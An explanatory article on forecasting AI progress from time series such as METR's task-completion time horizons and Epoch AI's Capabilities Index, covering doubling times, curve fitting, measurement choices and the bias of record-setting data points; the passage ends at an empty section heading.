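# Forecasting AI progress from time series, and checking the forecasts against what happened

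## What is forecast, and from what data

A time series is a list of dated measurements of the same quantity, such as a test score or a company's revenue. To forecast AI progress from one, forecasters fit a curve to the measurements and extend it past the last of them. The trend is the overall direction of the measurements, ignoring the scatter of single points. Forecasters who extend a trend assume that the forces behind it will keep working much as before, at least until the date they are forecasting.

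### The main series

Benchmark scores are the most familiar measure of AI progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that an AI model gets right. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. Over the same period, the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%.

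Series like these are short because a score cannot pass 100%. Once the best AI models all score near the top, the test no longer separates them and is said to be saturated. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND. Its preface discloses that language models did most of the drafting. When a test saturates, someone writes a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no long series to fit a trend line to.

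Two organisations have tried to build a longer series. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and publishes their time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an AI model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not the time the AI model spends on it, which is usually much shorter. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the series from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the AI model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant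 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities still follow an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account that draws on MIT Technology Review.

The other long series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model, much as chess ratings put players who have never met on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and uses it to combine around 40 benchmarks and rate around 200 AI models. The paper also extends the trend forward and calls the result a "naive forecast".

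The remaining series measure what people do with AI. Surveys repeated every few months track the share of firms that say they use it. Companies announce how many people use their products in a week or a month. Revenue often appears as a run rate, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a privately held company, outsiders depend on figures that the company chooses to announce or that reporters obtain. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts, so its revenue figures should become more reliable.

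### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Several of these quantities grow by multiplication: in each equal stretch of time they rise by the same factor. Growth of this kind is exponential, and its usual summary is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If the starting value is *y*₀ and the doubling time is *T* days, the value after *t* days is

*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

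METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, they double about 2.8 times a year, so they grow by a factor of about 6.9. If an AI model had a time horizon of one hour, its successor a year later would have one of about 6.9 hours.

On an ordinary chart such a series hugs the floor for years and then shoots up. Analysts therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount: 1 minute, 10 minutes and 100 minutes sit at equal distances. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why this helps:

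log₂ *y*(*t*) = log₂ *y*₀ + *t*/*T*.

That is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*T*. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a change in the doubling time bends it. The ECI needs no logarithmic axis because its scores already behave somewhat like logarithms. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

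The logarithmic scale also changes how large an error looks. A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, which take about two years and five months at 131 days each. So a forecaster who overestimates the level by a factor of 100 might be only that much too early, provided the true series grows at the same rate. Naam's objection to the famous charts depends on whether that condition holds. He compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with the length of real research tasks that AI models complete inside OpenAI, and finds a 33-fold gap at 80% success. He also finds that the lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If that slower growth continues, the gap will widen, and moving the forecast later by a fixed amount will not correct it.

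Equal distances on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's results without assuming that difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the relation is close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth on the chart can speed up while AI models cross that flat region, even if they keep improving at the same pace.

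### Trend, judgement and cause

An expert survey collects a date or a probability from each respondent and leaves the reasoning to them. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, to 2047. They add that how a question is framed can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Experts can consider information that no time series includes, but an outsider can't rerun their judgement on older data to see how well it would have done, a check that is routine for a fitted curve.

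A causal account starts from what drives progress (computing power, money, researchers' time) and works out what should follow. It can give a reason to expect a departure from the trend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January revision, put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. It nonetheless forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning's share of spending can rise quickly for a while, but not forever.

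Other causes would bend the line upwards. One is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI, so progress need not keep a constant doubling time. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research explained about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR for much of it.

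A plain trend forecast does not model the causes of the trend. This makes it a useful baseline, since anyone who fits the same curve to the same data gets the same answer, but it also means the forecast gives no warning when one of those causes is about to stop. In practice, most forecasters start from the trend line and then adjust.

### Values, dates and ranges

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes such an adjustment. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought the recent pace might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40.

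The 24 hours alone would be a point forecast, a single number with no indication of its likely error. The range from 15 to 40 hours is a prediction interval with a 60% chance of containing the outcome. A full distribution assigns a probability to every possible range of values, so a reader can find the chance of, say, more than 100 hours. Cotra's interval extends 9 hours below the median and 16 above, but it is nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, because 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24.

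Cotra forecast the value at a given date. One can also use the same straight line to forecast when a given value will be reached. The time needed to get from *y*₀ to a threshold *Y* is *T* × log₂(*Y*/*y*₀). The table applies both calculations to the doubling times METR published in January 2026, which differ according to how far back the data go.

| Data used | Doubling time | 60 minutes after one year | Time from 60 minutes to 40 hours |
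|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 34 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours | 23 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 16 months |

Between the slowest and the fastest rate, the value after a year differs almost fivefold, and the time needed to reach a given value differs by a factor of 2.2. The gap in values widens with a longer forecast, while the ratio of the times always equals the ratio of the doubling times. The 60-minute starting point is METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 followed just under a year later, and its estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. That interval counts against the 196-day rate over that year but is too wide to distinguish between the other two rates.

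People in the field call forecasts of dates timelines. The threshold may never be reached, so the distribution should keep some probability for "not by any date considered". Many of the events that people most want dated are also not values of any series. For example, Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences in when things happen. To get such a date from a trend line, a forecaster must first decide which time horizon or ECI score would amount to that event, and the data do not determine that choice.

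### Why these series are harder than sales or weather

Forecasters of AI progress have less data than forecasters of weather or shop sales. A weather station that records the temperature every hour collects 8,760 readings a year, and a shop forecasting its December sales can use data from many earlier Decembers. METR's January 2026 release covered 14 AI models. Seven of its estimates, in minutes, illustrate the data available to forecasters.

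| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

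The data points are unevenly spaced because they depend on when companies release something, and some are missing. METR says its page is not a complete record of the most capable AI models. The version with a last logged update of 8 May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Standard methods for forecasting monthly sales assume an observation every month and often a yearly cycle, and these series have neither.

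Most forecasts also concern the frontier, the best measured performance of any AI model released up to a given date. Only models that set a record count towards it, which leaves 11 of METR's 14 AI models. Claude Opus 4, for example, is left out of the table's frontier because o3 had already scored higher. The frontier can't fall, so a record set by a lucky measurement stands until another model beats it. The later GPT-4 beat the previous record by a tenth of a minute, far less than the uncertainty in either measurement.

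Changing how time horizons are measured also changes the estimates for models that have already been tested. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR enlarged its task suite, the fixed set of tasks behind the estimates, from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the first GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shrank from 165 days to 131. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20%.

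METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow may be more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reworked analysis did not vary the choice of tasks, though, and METR's doubling time fell by a fifth mainly because of a new choice of tasks.

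### The order of the work

The forecaster first builds the series by deciding which AI models count, which version of the test to use, and how to join old values to new ones. The forecaster then fits a curve to those points only and estimates how far the outcome could plausibly fall from it. Before anyone relies on the result, the forecaster backtests the method by fitting it to data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what came later. So that others can check the forecast, the forecaster publishes it with the data cutoff date, the version of the series used, and a rule for deciding what will count as the outcome. When the forecast date arrives, someone scores the forecast against the measurement. Few AI forecasts have reached this stage, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

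## Turning test results into one score per AI model

Most tests of AI models produce a percentage, which is a poor quantity to extrapolate because it can't exceed 100%. If a score of 60% gains 20 points a year, a straight line puts it at 120% after three years. In practice, scores level off before reaching 100%, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

The percentage also depends on which questions the test's writers picked. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at the same setting, with 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that some writers deliberately pick questions that existing AI models get wrong. A new benchmark may therefore start near zero by design.

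Equal steps in a score also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. A commenter on the December 2025 forum post *How to game the METR plot* put the combined score on METR's tasks at 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. That is a rise of only nine points in seven months, while METR's time horizon roughly tripled over the same three AI models.

METR and Epoch AI both convert raw results to another scale using ideas from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who took different tests. The theory assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores.

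### From task results to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 is based on 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR used this version until November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues extended the tasks and the method. Sixty-six of the tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take from a minute to around 30 hours. The last five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks of intermediate length, including fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 (8 hours).

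METR times the tasks by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish them as quickly as they can. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR estimated that using ordinary means would increase task lengths by about 25% on average. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

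These people are also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task in the suite therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone already familiar with the project might do comparable work much faster.

An AI model then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. Through these results it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

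*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and *β* are those that make the observed passes and fails most probable. METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 variants of one puzzle count as four tasks.

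Solving the equation for *t* gives the time horizon at any success rate:

*t*ₚ = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), and so *t*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6 are close to *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6. An AI model with exactly these values would have an 80% time horizon of 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) minutes, or about 71 minutes. With a steeper slope of *β* = 1, the same *h* would give an 80% time horizon of 3 hours. Two AI models with the same 50% time horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how long a task one could give them with reasonable confidence.

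A 50% time horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, not its chance of passing each one. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, passed about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. According to METR's January note, the same method gave time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

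METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. It draws task families at random from its own list, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve to the result. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the refitted values form the interval. Redrawing only the attempts would treat these 228 tasks as the only ones METR could have chosen, and make the interval far too narrow. On the older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January note, one of the original paper's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between AI models are a little more certain than such intervals suggest, because an unusually easy batch of tasks would raise all their scores.

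### How far METR's own choices move the result

The bootstrap accounts for random variation in the sampled tasks and attempts, but it treats the choice of curve and the human times as fixed. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much those assumptions matter. It mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

One weakness of the logistic fit is that failures on very short tasks can distort the time horizon. The curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them. If an AI model passes only 90% of a group of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, that curve fits the results very poorly, so the fitting procedure produces a flatter one. For a strong AI model, which passes most of the tasks it attempts, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's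 results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

The statistical mistake that led to that month's cut of up to 20% in recent time horizons had worked in the same direction. The software included a regularisation term, a penalty that grew with *β*² and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% time horizons of strong AI models, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered 80% time horizons in nearly every case.

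METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the same results. Some used S-shaped curves with a built-in failure rate on easy tasks, and others used local averages instead of a formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the AI model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AI models predicted best, which suggests that a separate slope for each AI model captures more noise than information. METR's figures imply that this version puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

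The choice of tasks made a larger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's score by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas most AI models' scores change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the fall comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 50% or less to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at the kind of optimisation they involve. Even if the gains are genuine, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the score.

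The human times are noisy too. METR calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks listed as longest, because many of those tasks will have times that came out too high by chance. An AI model that passes them is therefore credited with longer tasks than it completed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more, and people have completed timed attempts on few of the longest ones.

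METR tried two corrections. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent time horizons by 10 to 15%. The other correction, SIMEX, adds more noise to the human times, measures how the time horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes on all tasks and to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones. METR warns against relying on these figures because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon.

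The same attempts by the same AI model can therefore support time horizon estimates from about 5 to 12 hours. Almost all of that range lies inside the bootstrap interval, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. These corrections complicate forecasting because they mostly affect the newest AI models. Noise in the human times made little difference to 50% time horizons before Opus 4.5, and removing the public tasks mattered much more for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessors. Both corrections therefore lower the most recent part of the trend line and make recent growth look slower.

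### Whether the curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that frontier models' time horizons moved through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four, and its time horizon on the fitted curve was 59 minutes. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are also public, and many of those in this range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so a company could raise its models' time horizons by training on similar material. Companies have commercial reasons to do that even if they don't care about METR's chart.

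The post then claimed that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from fitting a logistic curve. It used only each AI model's overall score on HCAST, assumed a constant slope of 0.7, and still got a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of task length. Some fits were poor and the error bars became huge, but the trend remained exponential. Another commenter had already redone METR's chart by estimating the success rate separately around each task length, with no overall formula. This also widened the error bars, and the trend was again similar. The post's author accepted that the logistic fit probably doesn't matter.

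A simplified version of the suite shows why. Suppose METR had spread its tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings, and that each AI model passed every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each doubling of that length would then add about 6 percentage points to the overall score. The scores quoted earlier fit this well, since a threefold rise in time horizon, or about 1.6 doublings, came with a 9-point rise in the score. Any reasonable curve will turn a steady rise in the score into exponential growth in the time horizon, because the task lengths are spaced logarithmically.

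The steady rise still reflects improvement in the AI models. If they had stopped improving for a year, the time horizon would have stayed flat under every one of these curves. Fithian's re-estimate dropped the assumption that the step from 1 hour to 2 is the same size as the step from 8 to 16, and no choice of curve can test that assumption. The criticism that the tasks are few and that models can be trained on them also still holds. One of the original paper's authors agreed in the comments that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

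### The dispute over 80% time horizons

People who want to rely on an AI model care more about 80% success than 50%, and the estimates disagree much more at 80%. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that mainly compares growth curves, Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% time horizons are roughly ten times too long.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an 80% time horizon can be defined in two ways. Moss uses "typical time horizon" for the task length at which a model's success rate on tasks of typical difficulty falls to 80%, and "marginal time horizon" for the length at which its average success rate on all tasks of that length falls to 80%. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI model has *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1, so that it passes typical 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Suppose also that a third of tasks are as hard as typical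 tasks ten times their length, a third are typical, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth of their length. The model's success rates on 15-minute tasks are then 29%, 80% and 98%, which average 69%. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because a success rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. The average reaches 80% only when the tasks are shortened to 6 minutes, so the typical horizon is 15 minutes and the marginal horizon is 6. At 50%, the gains and losses balance and the two definitions agree.

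Moss estimated that difficulty varies very widely in METR's data. METR had reported an 80% time horizon of around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. For the best AI models in the data, the figure for random tasks was about 6 minutes, which seemed rather short even to Moss.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's number is already close to the marginal figure. METR's curve has no separate term for difficulty, so when an AI model fails a hard one-hour task, the failure lowers its estimated success rate on all one-hour tasks and flattens the curve. For the last AI model in the data, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% time horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical figure was about 110 minutes and the marginal figure about 5.

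Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is right. But Barry's similar reanalysis, which also used that definition, gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. The difference probably comes from tasks whose lengths researchers had guessed. Barry recalled that only around five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. If a researcher lists a three-hour task as one hour, it looks like an unusually hard one-hour task, and Moss's method counts that error as variation in difficulty. Barry calculated the time horizon using only tasks with measured times.

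Moss withdrew the claim that METR reports the typical time horizon, but still doubted that METR's figure matches either definition, and suspected that any 80% estimate from these data depends mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions. One of the formula-free methods in METR's March study estimates the success rate from all the tasks near a given length, hard and easy alike, which roughly matches the marginal definition. The study's figures imply that this method puts Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon at a little over an hour, about the same as the logistic curve does. This is strong evidence against a tenfold overstatement, though errors of a factor of two remain plausible.

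The 80% series also adds less information to the 50% series than it seems to, because both are calculated from the same *h* and *β*. An AI model that improves only on very long tasks can therefore end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% time horizon. If Moss's lower figures were right, forecast dates would be substantially later. In the version with exponential growth, the average date for an 80% time horizon of one month would move from February 2029 to October 2030.

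### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the trouble with time horizons comes from using human time to stand for difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human times. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its formula for the score that an AI model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))).

*C* is the AI model's ability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The formula has the same form as METR's curve, with ability replacing the logarithm of *h* and difficulty replacing the logarithm of *t*, except that the slope depends on the benchmark instead of the AI model. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores.

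The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope. WeirdML asks AI models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
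| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates AI models sharply when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates soon afterwards. WeirdML stays useful over a much wider range of ability but separates models less well at any one level. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes this trade-off to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only near that difficulty, while a test with a wide range has few questions near any particular model's level, so its results are noisy.

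The table also shows how the method compares AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An AI model that scored 25% on ARC-AGI and another that scored 39% on WeirdML would both be placed at 140. This works because other AI models have been tested on both benchmarks, and their scores show how a result on one translates into a result on the other. Longer chains of such overlaps connect AI models from different years. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues placed all the AI models and benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, which covered less than a fifth of the possible combinations of AI model and benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks.

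Epoch AI adjusts the test results before combining them. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make 25% the zero. For tests with known mistakes, it lowers the score that counts as perfect. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as a perfect score there. To get a combined score, an AI model also needs at least four results between 10% and 90%, because a result near either end shows only that the model is far below or far above the test's level. Hardly any AI model does well on the newest benchmarks yet, so Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

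Test scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them unchanged, and therefore every predicted score too. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore chooses two values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and places everything else relative to them. The scale has no natural zero, so an ECI of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130. Only comparisons of gaps are meaningful, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

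Ho and colleagues found the best-fitting values by least squares. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each AI model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o1-mini at 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0). The two anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Because the method estimates everything jointly, adding a benchmark or an AI model can change existing scores.

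The calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power, so the roughly steady growth at the frontier that Ho and colleagues found when they plotted the results against time was not built into the method. The method does assume that one number can describe an AI model, which is only partly true. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries using four separate skills instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. The scores also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding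 information.

The index and the time horizon largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. The rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon dates from the index's launch, though, and may not hold as both sets of tests change. The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks from which Epoch AI calculates the index.

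## Choosing the data points and joining versions of a test

A forecaster has to decide which AI models' scores to fit a curve to. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a chart of every model's score shows no obvious trend. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), selected the data points in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each.

Epoch AI and METR usually keep only the models that set a record, and plot each at its release date. Another option is to plot the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leave out minor variants. A forecaster can also turn the records into a value for every day, either by carrying the best score forward until a model beats it, which makes the chart look like a staircase, or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

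### How a burst of releases changes the slope

An invented series shows how much the choice of data points can matter. Four AI models, released in months 0, 6, 12 and 18, score 100, 103, 106 and 109. In month 21 a company releases a model that scores 116, then three minor upgrades in months 22, 23 and 24 that score 117, 118 and 119. The table gives the least-squares line for each selection of points, using monthly values instead of daily ones for simplicity.

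| Selection | Values fitted | Slope (points per year) | Forecast for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at release | 8 | 9.7 | 127.4 |
| Main named releases | 5 | 8.1 | 123.5 |
| Best so far, carried forward | 25 | 8.8 | 123.7 |
| Best so far, interpolated | 25 | 8.8 | 124.9 |

Least squares gives every point the same weight. Half of the eight records fall in the last four months, so they pull the line towards the recent, faster stretch. If the company had skipped the upgrades in months 22 and 23, its progress would have been the same, but the fitted line would have been flatter. The two monthly selections avoid this because they weight each stretch of time by its length.

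Filling in daily values between test results has drawbacks. In this example, all 730 daily values over two years come from eight test results, so software that treats the days as independent will report a far too narrow confidence interval. Interpolation also uses information from the future, because the value for month 19 depends on an AI model that nobody outside the company could test until month 21. Carrying the record forward avoids that, but it treats every gap between releases as a period without progress.

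### Lucky scores and the bias of records

If luck raises the last AI model's score from 119 to 123, the slope of the records rises from 9.7 to 10.5 points a year. If luck instead raises the score of the month 6 model from 103 to 107, the slope falls to 8.6, partly because the 106 in month 12 is no longer a record and drops out of the series.

Random error at the end of a series distorts a forecast most, because the forecast starts there, and in METR's series the newest point has also tended to be the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but its wide confidence interval included GPT-5.2's estimate. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Successive records on the ECI are also hard to tell apart. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and the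 next record-holder, o3, at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Gemini's interval overlaps those of both o3 and o1, which held the record before Gemini.

Errors in a series of records don't average out, because an AI model with an unlucky score is less likely to set a record. Suppose ten AI models of equal ability are tested one after another, and their scores have a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, about three of them will set a record, counting the first, and the record will be 1.1 points above their true ability after two tests, 2.3 points after five and 3.1 points after ten. A chart of the records would show progress even though all the models were equally able.

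Real AI models improve over time, and when each one is much better than the last, few of the records are due to luck. The bias then mostly raises the level of the trend line. It also steepens the line if more companies compete near the frontier over time, because each record then goes to the luckiest of a larger group. METR says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions. If errors of that size were independent, the highest estimate among five equally capable AI models would be about 50% too high. The true bias must be smaller, because the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error.

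Choosing data points by the AI model's name avoids selecting them by score, but it depends on which releases companies call their main ones, and Epoch AI's version covers only three companies. A forecaster can also fit the curve to every AI model that scored close to the record when it was released. This uses more data and gives less weight to models that set records by luck.

### Release dates, test dates and unreleased AI models

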